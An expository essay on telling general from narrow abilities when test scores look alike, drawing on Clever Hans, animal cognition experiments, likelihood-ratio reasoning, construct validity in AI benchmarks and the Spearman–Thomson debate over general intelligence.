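# Telling a general capacity from a narrow one when test results look the same

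## What a test score says about the ability behind it

Psychologists, animal researchers and people who evaluate AI models can't observe an ability directly, so they infer it from behaviour, most often from the share of test questions that a subject gets right. This inference is risky because a broad ability that works across many situations and a narrower one that happens to fit the test can produce the same right answers. The textbook case is Clever Hans, a horse that several prominent German naturalists credited with arithmetic in 1904.

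Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had spent four years teaching his horse Hans, and he showed the results free of charge in a Berlin courtyard. Oskar Pfungst (1911) lists what visitors saw in *Clever Hans*. The horse answered by tapping a forefoot, moving its head or walking over to an object. For 2/5 plus 1/2 it tapped nine, then ten. It gave the factors of 28, told the time to the minute, spelled German words using numbered rows of letters and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put Hans at about the level of a child of 13 or 14. The horse also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made a simple trick unlikely. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, found none of the signals that trainers use.

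Pfungst, a psychologist in Berlin, ran the decisive tests that October and November. He reasoned that a horse that can calculate will do so whether or not the questioner knows the answer. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. Then they repeated the problem with a questioner who knew both numbers. To test the role of sight, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders and stood first outside the horse's view, then inside it.

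| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 trials right | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

| Task | Questioner in view | Questioner out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping a number, wearing large blinders | 89% of 56 trials right | 6% of 35 |

Pfungst alternated the trials with and without knowledge, so tiredness or sulking could not explain the horse's failures. Hans wore the blinders in both sight conditions, so discomfort could not explain them either. An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had nearly led to the opposite conclusion. Hans kept craning round the edge, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner. He got 72% of those doubtful trials right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, and by that count Hans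 was right more than half the time without seeing anyone.

The horse was watching the questioner's head. People who put a question to Hans leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and the lean started the tapping. When the count reached the number they expected, they relaxed, their heads jerked upward a little, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by doing it on purpose: he asked for 13, stayed bent until the count reached 20, and got 20. In the laboratory he then played the horse himself, tapping with his hand while 25 people each thought of a number, and 23 of them made the same involuntary movement. Von Osten's own jerk, by Pfungst's estimate, measured a fifth of a millimetre at most. (Retellings often have Hans reading faces, as does the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. But a questioner could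 stand with his back to the horse and still get the right answer.)

So Hans did have an ability, though not the one claimed for him. A *capacity* here means whatever in a system lets it succeed at a class of tasks. A *general capacity* works across many contexts, including ones the system has never met. A *narrow capacity* depends on particular cues, materials or situations, but it may still cover every item of a given test, as Hans's covered everything von Osten asked. The questioner's movements were what researchers now call a *shortcut*, an unintended regularity in the test that makes it possible to answer correctly without the ability being tested.

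### Whether, how and how far

Much of the dispute over Hans arose because people treated three questions as one: whether the horse succeeded, how it succeeded, and how far its success extended.

Success on a test is easy to measure, usually by an *aggregate success rate*, the share of correct answers averaged over trials, items or subjects. Let s be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rate over n trials is then (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n, and it estimates the chance of a right answer on a fresh trial. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give conditions under which such an estimate is sound: there are enough trials, they are independent draws from one source, and nobody has fitted the subject to those trials. A regular visitor to the courtyard could reasonably have put the chance that von Osten's horse would answer his next easy question correctly at about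 nine in ten, and would have been right without any theory of how the horse did it.

The success rate measured the horse and his questioner together. When Pfungst asked the questions, Hans tapped seven correctly in 53% of trials in the first half and 96% in the second. Pfungst attributed the improvement to his own practice as questioner, though anyone looking only at the scores would have concluded that Hans was learning.

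A success rate alone can't show how the horse succeeded, because any finite set of results fits more than one mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* quotes the biologist Sara Shettleworth as saying that the field aims to find out how animals do what they do, as well as whether they can do something clever.

A *transfer test* checks how far a success extends by presenting new cases without further training. Von Osten had in effect run one. Hans solved problems that had never come up in his lessons, and von Osten took this as proof that the horse understood what numbers mean. This reasoning sounds plausible and people still use it, but it failed here because only the sums were new. The man asking them still knew the answer and stood beside the horse, so Hans could use the same shortcut. Pfungst's trials varied this condition, which von Osten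 had kept constant.

The range of Hans's success was a second clue, which von Osten missed because he taught so carefully. He never went on to five until he was satisfied that the horse had mastered four. Pfungst thought that if von Osten had jumped ahead and asked for the logarithm of 1000, he would have been amazed to find that nothing was difficult for Hans. The horse succeeded far beyond what his lessons could explain, on any subject where the questioner knew the answer, but only within about four and a half metres of the questioner, a limit that an ability to do arithmetic would not have.

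Calling an ability "narrow" therefore describes its range and is not a criticism. Hans noticed movements that a circus manager, a crowd of horse experts and the people making them had all missed, and he reacted in about three tenths of a second. A narrow explanation also shouldn't be accepted by default because it seems more modest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that researchers often treat simple learned association as the "null hypothesis" about an animal, accepting it until someone refutes it. The design of an experiment justifies treating a statistical null hypothesis this way, but learned association is one of several rival theories about the animal's mind and needs evidence like the others.

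Breadth is also a matter of degree, and a score can support a claim at one level of breadth but not at the next. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was long the main test of image recognition. Between 2010 and 2015, the reported error rate fell from 28.2% to 3.57%. When other researchers later rebuilt the test with new photographs using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse but ranked in the same order. The ranking also stayed the same on several quite different image collections, although small corruptions of the images made performance drop sharply. An ImageNet score can therefore support the claim that one model classifies images better than another, even on other collections, but the claim that a model misclassifies 4% of images hardly applies beyond the original test.

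The distinction matters for cases nobody has tested. If Hans can add, a stranger can take him to market and have him check a bill, but if he is responding to the questioner's head movements, the stranger needs to know the total already. Both explanations fit every performance in the courtyard, but they predict different results at the market, where someone would be relying on the horse's answer.

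### Mistakes in both directions

Hans had a narrow capacity that looked general. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a subject may have the general ability but fail because the test does not suit it. Psychologists distinguish *performance*, which is what a subject does on a test, from *competence*, the underlying ability that the test is meant to reveal.

The distinction between competence and performance is necessary but easy to abuse, and von Osten abused it freely. When Hans insisted that two times two was five, von Osten blamed stubbornness. When Hans failed with a questioner who did not know the answer, the explanation was that the horse had sensed the ignorance and lost respect. Any failure can be excused this way. An honest appeal to hidden competence needs an interfering factor that somebody can remove or hold constant. The alternating trials were so damaging because they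 held mood constant, since an ordinary bad mood would have spoiled both kinds of trial.

A long dispute about infants illustrates both mistakes. Mitchell recounts how, in 2007, researchers showed babies a puppet struggling up a hill. One character pushed it up, another pushed it down, and nearly all the babies then reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants judge others by how they behave. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce, the babies' choices followed it, and when both scenes had a bounce, the babies split evenly, so they seemed to be using a shortcut. In 2015 the original study's first author, J. K. Hamlin, replied that the new scenes differed in small ways that might have kept infants from seeing that the climber was trying to get anywhere. If so, an unsuitable test had hidden a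 real competence. Then in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper, which suggests that researchers had spent years trying to explain an effect that had not been firmly established.

The required answer format often keeps an AI model's score from reflecting its ability. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and found that 21.1% require answers in a structured format. Such formats can be hard for a model to produce, so it may solve a problem and still be marked wrong. They recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries. They also describe an evaluation that ran the same tasks repeatedly and found the best answers among those the model was least likely to give, which means a single attempt would usually have recorded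 a failure on tasks the model could do.

The tests showed only that Hans could not count, and Pfungst was also careful not to conclude that no horse could. He noted that a life spent mostly chained in a stall was poor preparation for displaying whatever mind a horse has. He doubted that better methods would have brought out real thinking, but he left the possibility open.

### Construct validity

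The courtyard exhibitions lacked *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. (A construct is an ability or trait, such as reasoning, that nobody can observe directly.) *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three views of what construct validity requires, and Hans does badly under all three.

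Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to observable behaviour, and that a test is valid if its scores show the relations that theory predicts. If Hans could add fractions, he ought to have found the number one easy, but he usually tapped two instead, and von Osten himself said that left and right had given the horse more trouble than all the work on fractions. For Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score, and each conclusion needs its own support. There was plenty of support for concluding that Hans would answer von Osten correctly the next day, but very little for concluding that he understood numbers. Denny Borsboom's account is the strictest, because it requires that the ability exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Hans's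 scores did not meet this condition, since another person's head movements caused the differences in them.

Freiesleben favours the Cronbach and Meehl view for language models. This view does not require anyone to show that a model possesses "reasoning" as an inner attribute. It asks for scores on many related tests, which are easy to collect from a model but hard to collect from people. Borsboom objects that few psychological terms can be defined by their relations alone. The objection has some force for a word as loose as "reasoning", but a network of expected relations at least gives a tester something to check, and it would have revealed the problem early in von Osten's case.

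Many AI benchmarks come with no such check. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 53.4% presented some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The first figure may overstate how many were well validated, because the reviewers accepted fairly light evidence, including authors' suggestions that their design better captured what users want. Both figures are somewhat uncertain because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, and because the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

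The reviewers take GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, as their worked example. They accept it as a generally valid measure of how well a model does grade-school mathematics. When people treat the same score as a measure of logical reasoning, the reviewers ask for a clearer account of how the two are related.

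## How a general system and a narrow one can give the same results

Pfungst could settle the question about Clever Hans because the two explanations predicted different results when the questioner did not know the answer, and he could arrange for such a questioner. Often nobody has thought of a condition that would separate the explanations, or nobody can arrange it, and then even excellent scores leave the question open. Philosophers of science call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory and gives no reason to choose between them.

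1. A test contains a finite number of items, and a general principle covers far more cases than that.
2. On those items, some narrower cue, or some combination of cues, points to the same answers as the principle.
3. A subject that uses the principle and a subject that uses the cue will therefore give the same answers, and if they slip equally often, they will get about the same score.
4. So the score cannot show which kind of subject took the test.

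Most of the dispute is about the second premise. It is trivially true if any feature counts as a "cue", since a subject could have memorised the items one by one. It becomes a serious worry when the subject could easily have noticed the cue.

The philosopher Marta Halina (2022), in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, discusses an experiment with rooks that Amanda Seed and colleagues published in 2006. Each bird had to get food out of a transparent tube with two traps, one that worked and one harmless lookalike. In tube A the food could slide over the top of the lookalike. In tube B the lookalike had no bottom, so the food dropped through and the bird could pick it up. Seven of eight rooks learned to solve one tube, and all seven then solved the other. A bird could do this by knowing that food falls into a hole and stays there if the hole has a floor, or by having learned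 to keep food away from the black disc at the bottom of the working trap, which was in both tubes. Seed's team then built tubes C and D, which turned the old lookalikes into working traps and had no useful visual cue in common. One rook, Guillem, solved both, and the other six did not.

### How strongly a result favours one account

A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a result if one account is true, divided by its probability if the rival account is true. Suppose that each question on a test has two possible answers, and that the general account and the narrow account both predict 85% correct on ordinary trials. Any score is then equally probable under both accounts, so the ratio is always 1. More trials of the same kind give a more precise estimate of the subject's accuracy, but they don't help decide between the accounts. Boyle (2021), in *Replication, Uncertainty and Progress in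 Comparative Cognition*, makes the related point that in a field whose theories are this unsettled, a replication, like the original experiment, is often open to more than one interpretation.

Now suppose that the tester finds ten trials on which the cue no longer points to the right answer. The general account still predicts 85%, but a subject that relies on the cue can only guess, so the narrow account predicts 50%. The subject gets eight right. There are 45 ways to choose which eight, so the probabilities are:

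General account: 45 × 0.85⁸ × 0.15² ≈ 0.276

Narrow account: 45 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.044

The ratio is about 6.3 to 1 in favour of the general account. Each right answer multiplies it by 1.7 (0.85/0.5) and each wrong answer by 0.3 (0.15/0.5), so one wrong answer cancels more than two right ones.

The defender of the narrow account can now add a second cue that did point to the right answer on those ten trials. The amended account also predicts 85%, and the ratio returns to 1 whatever the score.

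| Right out of ten | General account against one cue | General account against two cues |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 to 1 for the narrow account | 1 to 1 |
| 7 | 1.1 to 1 for the general account | 1 to 1 |
| 8 | 6.3 to 1 for the general account | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | about 200 to 1 for the general account | 1 to 1 |

The tester can design new trials that separate the principle from both cues, but the defender can then add a third. Mathematically, they could repeat this forever.

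But the ratio depends on whether the second cue was proposed before or after the test. Suppose there were ten equally plausible candidates beforehand, and only one would have led to 85% correct answers on these trials, while the other nine would have left the subject guessing. Then the probability of eight right answers, if the subject uses some second cue, is 0.1 × 0.276 + 0.9 × 0.044, or about 0.067, and the result still favors the general account by about 4 to 1. If somebody had good reason beforehand to expect exactly that cue, the ratio is 1.

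A likelihood ratio also doesn't determine what odds anyone should start from. Someone who thought the two accounts equally probable should now favour the general one by 6.3 to 1, but someone who started at 20 to 1 against it should still be at about 3 to 1 against.

### The rope experiment

In *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences*, Povinelli and Henley (2020) argue that a sceptic doesn't need to look for another cue. They distinguish *first-order* reasoning, which works with relations an animal can perceive, such as "pull here and the block comes closer", from *higher-order* reasoning, which works with concepts like force or weight that group together situations that may look nothing alike. In their view, no possible pattern of results in the usual experiments could show that an animal needed higher-order reasoning.

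They make the case with their own experiment. Seven adult chimpanzees, which had spent seventeen years in studies of this sort and were expert with hooks, rakes and ropes, had to pull in a wooden block that carried food. The block slid along a channel in a table and had a peg on its near end. On some trials the ape had a hook to catch the peg. On others an experimenter put a closed loop of rope round the peg, or laid an untied rope round it with both ends towards the ape. If the ape pulled only one end of the untied rope, the rope slipped off the peg, so it had to hold both ends at once. Each ape had 12 trials of each type, with 30 seconds per trial.

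No ape failed with the hook or the loop. With the untied rope, two of the seven succeeded on the first trial and one on the second. Most then improved quickly. From the sixth trial on, five apes finished with both ends in hand in 34 of 35 trials, while the other two, Megan and Mindy, did so in 6 of 14.

Povinelli and Henley argue that the five apes' quick learning doesn't show they had grasped how a rope transmits force, because nobody has a theory of how fast an animal without that concept would learn the same thing. An ape can succeed just by noticing that the block stays put when it pulls one length of rope and moves when it pulls two. The number of trials may also understate how many chances an ape had to learn, because watching the far end slide away, slip round the peg and drop out of reach may provide several lessons in one trial. The loop trials fit this narrower explanation fairly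 well, since six of the seven apes came to grab both lengths of the loop too, when one would have been enough, although holding both did save them some effort.

Povinelli and Henley would not have changed their minds even if the apes had scored perfectly from the first trial. A task must be similar enough to an animal's past experience for the animal to make sense of it, but different enough that the animal can't solve it by relying on that experience. They think that experimenters judge this balance by intuition and have no principled way to strike it. These apes had nearly twenty years of experience with ropes, plastic chains and burlap sacks, so anything rope-like would resemble something they knew.

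This happens because of what they call *asymmetric dependency*. An animal that reasons about force must also perceive ropes, pegs and movement, but an animal can perceive all of those without having a concept of force. The higher-order account therefore includes the whole first-order account and adds something to it. If the shared part is enough to produce the behaviour, success is not evidence that the animal also has a concept of force.

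To get around this difficulty, a reviewer of Povinelli and Henley's paper suggested testing whether an ape new to the task would spit water into a narrow tube fixed to the wall to float up a peanut at the bottom. Orangutans have done this. Povinelli and Henley point out that the experimenters had made the tube too narrow for fingers, fastened it down and removed every stick, which left little to try except spitting. The ape may also have meant only to touch the peanut with the water, as it would have with a stick. In the original study, the orangutans took about nine minutes on average to spit for the first time, and much less time after that.

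Povinelli and Henley limit their claim to experiments that present objects to animals and measure whether, or how fast, the animals master causal facts about those objects. They leave open whether a different kind of test could do better, and they would start by studying human adults. If researchers knew how higher-order thinking changes the speed and accuracy of simple judgements in people, they would know what to look for in apes.

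Povinelli and Henley show that it is very hard to find a result that first-order reasoning *could not* produce, but evidence rarely has to meet that standard. In the worked example, a subject with only one cue would also get eight out of ten right about 4% of the time. To calculate a ratio for the rope experiment, somebody has to say what first-order reasoning does badly or slowly. Povinelli and Henley are right that their opponents have never done this, but they haven't done it either. While the limits of first-order reasoning are unknown, the claim that it can explain every result is also an assumption. Their argument is stronger as a criticism of the state of the theory than as a conclusion about chimpanzees.

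### What a rival explanation owes

Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, had answered an earlier version of this argument, which concerned whether chimpanzees understand what others see. She compares the argument to a puzzle that the philosopher Carl Hempel described in 1958. If a theoretical term serves its purpose, it connects some observations with others, so a law that connects those observations directly could replace it. Similarly, a rule that runs straight from what an animal perceives to what it does could replace a concept in the animal's head. Hempel did not conclude that scientists should give up theoretical terms. Halina argues that an objection that applies to every theory in science is no special reason to doubt theories about animals. She accepts that no single experiment can exclude the direct rule, but a varied set of experiments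 can count against it if the situations share the underlying state but have no observable cue in common.

In a companion paper, *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, Halina argues that rival explanations, like any hypothesis, need more than a good fit with the data. Suppose a scale registers only changes of a kilogram or more, and gives the same reading for a runner before and after a marathon. This is good evidence that the runner did not lose five kilograms. It is no evidence that the runner did not lose half a kilogram, even though it fits that claim equally well, because the scale would have given the same reading either way. Halina takes the general rule from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that data support a hypothesis only if the test would probably have exposed it had it been false. If somebody proposes a cue after seeing the results, and would have proposed a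 different one had the results been different, the cue has not faced such a test. Mayo compares this to a man who fires at a board and then paints a target around the holes.

So anyone who proposes a *confound*, some other factor that may have produced the result, should have independent evidence for it. Halina gives examples of good and bad practice. Critics of an early experiment on competition over food suggested that low-ranking chimpanzees avoided one piece because a dominant animal had been free to approach it and had scared them off. That was a fair objection, since researchers already knew how subordinate chimpanzees behave around dominant ones. A critic of an experiment on ravens suggested that a barrier had interfered with the birds' memory of where food was, but cited no study showing that barriers affect ravens this way. In the worked example, the sceptic would likewise need independent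 evidence to justify picking one cue out of the ten.

The philosopher Robert Lurz, in a commentary on Halina's paper, found a gap in this argument. Some narrow rivals have evidence of their own. Chimpanzees are known to follow the gaze of others, for instance, which supports a rule about lines of gaze. If such a rule predicts the same results as the general account, the experiment could not have shown that the general account was false if the rule were true instead. Kristin Andrews, in another commentary, added that nobody knows how often an animal without the general concept would pass these tests. Halina replied that if sceptics choose their rules by looking at which experiments succeeded, those experiments could never have counted against those rules. That is a good answer to a sceptic who makes up rules as needed, but it does not rule out Lurz's rule, which has independent support. Only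 an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results could do that.

### A narrow rival that is not very narrow

Halina's 2022 paper makes the sceptic's case harder to dismiss. *Associative learning* is learning that one event goes with another, or that an action has a certain outcome. Simona Ginsburg, Eva Jablonka and others have proposed that many animals have an especially powerful form of it, *unlimited associative learning*. These animals can learn about new combinations of stimuli and new patterns of action, connect events that are separated in time, and build on what they have already learned. Its proponents think almost all vertebrates have this ability, along with some arthropods, such as insects, and some molluscs, such as octopuses.

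An animal that can associate nearly anything with anything needs some way to ignore most of what it meets. In the model Halina describes, the animal constantly predicts what it will sense next and learns from its errors, giving most weight to those that have proved reliable. Colour is a poor guide to what a barrier will do, because barriers come in every colour, but solid objects never pass through one another and unsupported ones always fall. Crows and their relatives get plenty of practice with these regularities because they spend much of their youth handling objects. A bird that had learned them could solve all four tubes, including the two on which the black disc was no help. If anything, the model predicts Guillem's success, and it is harder to explain why the other six birds failed.

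The model also fits a result from Schrauf and Call. In their study, great apes tended to choose the rope that hanging food made harder to pull, but they did worse when an arbitrary colour marked the containers with food. Povinelli and Henley accept this difference and attribute it to a sensitivity to effort that comes from evolution and long practice.

At this point the "narrow" rival has become quite general. It extends to new situations that look different from the old ones, as long as the same regularity holds, and that is most of what people wanted from a general capacity. People in the debate often confuse "associative", which describes how an animal acquired an ability, with "narrow", which describes how widely the ability applies. An associative ability can be broad, and an ability that involves real reasoning can be narrow. For example, Seed and colleagues suggested that Guillem might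 be able to reason about the solidity of objects but not about gravity.

Halina would rather see researchers develop new hypotheses and compare them by the errors and limits each one predicts. Ruling out a simple cue does not leave human-like reasoning as the only possibility, and there are probably many hypotheses that nobody has written down. She does not ask for more experiments to rule out unlimited associative learning, because she too denies that association is the default explanation.

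### Morgan's canon and the appeal to simplicity

In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan laid down the rule now known as *Morgan's canon*, that nobody may explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Many people prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well, and in the study of animals they usually cite the canon. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, calls it perhaps the most misrepresented statement in the history of comparative psychology. Morgan was wary of simple explanations, but the canon is usually misread as a preference for them, a mistake that *Morgan's Canon* (2019), an encyclopedia entry, traces back to 1896. *Revisiting Morgan's Canon* (2022), an abstract from a meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association, gives the example of a dog that won't meet its owner's eye after chewing a shoe. The simplest explanation is the human one,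 in terms of what the dog knows, and Morgan meant his canon to guard against explanations like that.

Fitzpatrick observes in *Against Morgan's Canon* that the canon still strongly influences the field. However, working scientists may not use it quite as philosophers suppose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a 2025 survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists, who did not seem to think that the canon separates association from cognition.

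Simplicity is a poor way to choose between the two explanations because the result depends on what one counts. *Adjudicating and Interpretating Morgan's Canons* (2022) lists processes, energy, structures and inputs as things people have counted. Povinelli and Henley count components, and they are right that first-order reasoning alone has fewer than first-order and higher-order reasoning together. Their opponents can count rules, and they would be equally right that a single concept of force could replace separate rules for ropes, hooks and sticks and reduce the number of connections between situations and responses.

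A growing list of rules can quickly lose credibility. In the worked example, the general account predicts success on three new tests in advance, and each time the sceptic explains the success with a new rule, chosen afterwards from ten that had seemed equally plausible. Each test then favours the general account by about 4 to 1, and the three together by about 69 to 1. The list's length alone would not have this effect, but its defenders could have drawn up a different list for almost any results.

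When those conditions don't hold, a list can be a reasonable explanation. Pfungst used one movement to explain why Hans started tapping and another to explain why he stopped, and he confirmed that each had its effect. A single learning process may also produce many rules, in which case the number of rules doesn't measure how complicated the animal is. Sometimes animals fail where the list predicts they will. Six of Seed's seven rooks solved the tubes with the black disc but did not solve both of the tubes without it. A cue explains those birds' results better than the principle does.

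### Several dimensions in place of a yes or no

Starzak and Gray (2021), in *Towards ending the animal cognition war*, think the canon could at most break ties between explanations that are otherwise equal. They also doubt that the field is divided over facts. Researchers on both sides would probably agree on which problems a chimpanzee or a crow can solve, but disagree about what counts as "causal understanding". So Starzak and Gray drop the yes-or-no question and describe how an animal handles causal information along three dimensions.

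One dimension is the *sources* an animal can learn from: its own actions, the actions of others, or events in which nobody acts. New Caledonian crows can infer an object's weight from watching it move in a breeze, but they show no ability to imitate other crows. Another is *integration*, how well an animal combines information of different kinds or sources. Human toddlers of 24 months can learn that one event predicts another and still fail to cause the first event themselves to get the second. The last is *explicitness*, how flexibly an animal can use what it knows. A piping plover's grasp of predators is broad in the information it draws on but narrow in the behavior it supports. The plover uses a good deal of information to decide whether another animal is a predator, but its only response is to pretend that its wing is broken.

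A profile of this sort can record such differences, which a verdict would leave out, and Starzak and Gray do not assume that humans would get full marks on it. The profile does not remove the underdetermination, because somebody still has to interpret each animal's test results to place it on each dimension. An unnoticed cue could raise a score for integration as easily as it could lead to a verdict of "understands causes". Starzak and Gray admit that they have no scale for turning behaviour into positions. Each dimension also has several parts, which they suggest averaging, and this would bring back some of the blurring they set out to avoid. They also concede that success on one test of explicitness may not predict success on the others well, in which case "explicitness" would be a name for several separate abilities.

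## When scores on many tests rise together: one general ability or many small ones

If people's scores on one test barely predict their scores on another, the two tests probably measure different abilities. When the same people do well on test after test, the cause could be one general ability or many small ones. Psychologists have argued about which it is for more than a century. AI researchers now face the same question, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

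Scores on different mental tests correlate positively in many kinds of populations, an undisputed pattern that psychologists call the *positive manifold*. A *correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores go together, from 1 (perfectly in step) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (exactly opposed).

### Spearman's general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman argued for a single underlying ability in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He tested how finely 24 children at a village school could tell apart pitches, lights and weights. He compared the results with three rankings of their intelligence, one for cleverness at school and two for common sense outside it. All nine correlations were positive and averaged 0.38.

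Errors of measurement weaken a correlation, so Spearman corrected for them. The intelligence rankings correlated with one another at 0.55 on average, and the sensory tests at only 0.25. He divided the 0.38 accordingly:

0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 1.02

A true correlation can't exceed 1, and another version of the calculation gave 0.96, so he settled on 1.00. He concluded that what the intelligence rankings had in common was also what the sensory tests had in common. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, and the correction raised this to about 1, which was right because they had aimed at the same bands. The arithmetic works, but with so few children the result is fragile. If the sensory tests had correlated with one another at 0.35, the corrected correlation would have been 0.87.

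At a preparatory school Spearman found a more specific pattern. The four school subjects fell into nearly the same order whatever he compared them with:

| Correlation with | Classics | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling pitches apart | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Musical talent | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A single *general factor*, which psychologists write as *g*, would produce this kind of order. Suppose a person's score on test 1 is a₁ × g plus something specific to that test, and their score on test 2 is a₂ × g plus something specific to test 2. Here a₁ and a₂ are the tests' *loadings*, which measure how strongly each test depends on g. If every score has a standard deviation of 1 and the tests share nothing but g, their correlation is a₁ × a₂. Any two rows of the table should then be proportional to each other. Spearman's rows are roughly proportional,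 with pitch figures that are 1.05, 1.14, 1.06 and 0.88 times the music figures.

Spearman attributed the correlations between test scores to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Most of the later argument has been about whether there is one function or a group of them.

### Thomson's many small abilities

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the data did not require a general factor. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent abilities, which he called *bonds*, and that each test draws on a random share of them. He never said what a bond was, and some might be inherited and others learned.

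The correlation between two tests follows in a few steps.

1. Let there be 1,000 bonds. People differ in the strength of each one, with a variance of 1, and being strong in one bond says nothing about being strong in another.
2. Test 1 draws on a share p₁ = 0.36 of the bonds, which is 360 of them, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths. Test 2 draws on a share p₂ = 0.64, which is 640.
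3. Because each test draws at random, test 2 picks up about 64% of the bonds that test 1 uses. The tests therefore share about 0.36 × 0.64 × 1,000 ≈ 230 bonds.
4. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the two scores have variances of 360 and 640. Only the shared bonds make the scores vary together, so their covariance is about 230.
5. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations: 230.4 / (√360 × √640) = 230.4 / 480 = 0.48.

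With N bonds in place of 1,000, the same steps give

r = p₁p₂N / (√(p₁N) × √(p₂N)) = √(p₁p₂)

This is Spearman's formula with √p as the loading. Two more tests, with shares of 0.25 and 0.81, fill out the table:

| | Test 2 (p = 0.64) | Test 3 (p = 0.25) | Test 4 (p = 0.81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 (p = 0.36) | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Test 2 (p = 0.64) | | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Test 3 (p = 0.25) | | | 0.45 |

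A single general factor with loadings of 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 gives the same six correlations. Spearman checked for a general factor by taking two rows and two columns of the correlation table, multiplying crosswise and seeing whether the difference was about zero. Here 0.30 × 0.72 − 0.54 × 0.40 is exactly zero, even though the correlations were produced without a general factor. The pattern also doesn't depend on a few bonds that every test uses. Ten tests that each draw on half the bonds all correlate at 0.5, but on average only one bond in a thousand is used by all ten.

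Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary fitted a modern version of Thomson's model in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013). They concluded that the two models are "statistically indistinguishable", though the models imply very different things about how the brain works. A table of correlations is equally probable under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many people take the tests.

The geometry of the scores might still separate the models, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi suggests in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010). With one factor and twelve tests, everyone's expected scores would lie along a single line in twelve-dimensional space, whereas with a large number of bonds they would not have to. Shalizi offers this only as an idea. It would also work only if whatever is specific to a test were noise, because lasting differences in specific skills would pull people's expected scores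 off the line too.

Tredoux (2025), who sides with Spearman, thinks Thomson only cut g into pieces. Thomson said that the laws of probability alone would produce the pattern, but Tredoux points out that the model also depends on a substantial assumption, that every bond is in principle useful on every test. If verbal tests drew on one pool of bonds and spatial tests on another, the two kinds would not correlate at all. Tredoux also objects that hard problems usually need steps in the right order, and nothing organises a set of independent bonds.

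These are fair criticisms of the model as a theory of thinking. But it still matters whether g is a single ability or a thousand bonds, because if it is bonds, someone could lose or improve one without changing the others.

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) summarises three objections to Thomson's model that Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck drew from evidence beyond the correlation table. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, though one would expect a narrow test to use few bonds. Second, scanning a display and scanning one's memory seem unrelated but correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific skill, though losing some bonds ought to impair many. The first two objections assume that people can tell by looking at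 a test how many bonds it uses, or which ones. Nobody has an independent way to count bonds, and this protects Thomson's model from these two objections but also makes it hard to test. The evidence from brain damage is a more serious problem for the model.

### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, *mutualism*, in which separate abilities strengthen one another during development. A better short-term memory helps a child work out better strategies, for example, and those strategies use memory more efficiently. They compare the mind to a lake. If some lakes have cleaner water, more plants and more kinds of fish than others, a biologist need not explain this by a single "lake quality", because the parts of an ecosystem affect one another.

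In their model each ability i has a level xᵢ that changes over time:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The first part describes growth at a speed set by aᵢ towards a ceiling Kᵢ, which the ability would reach by itself given limits such as the size of the neural system behind it. The second part adds the help from every other ability j, with strength Mᵢⱼ. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

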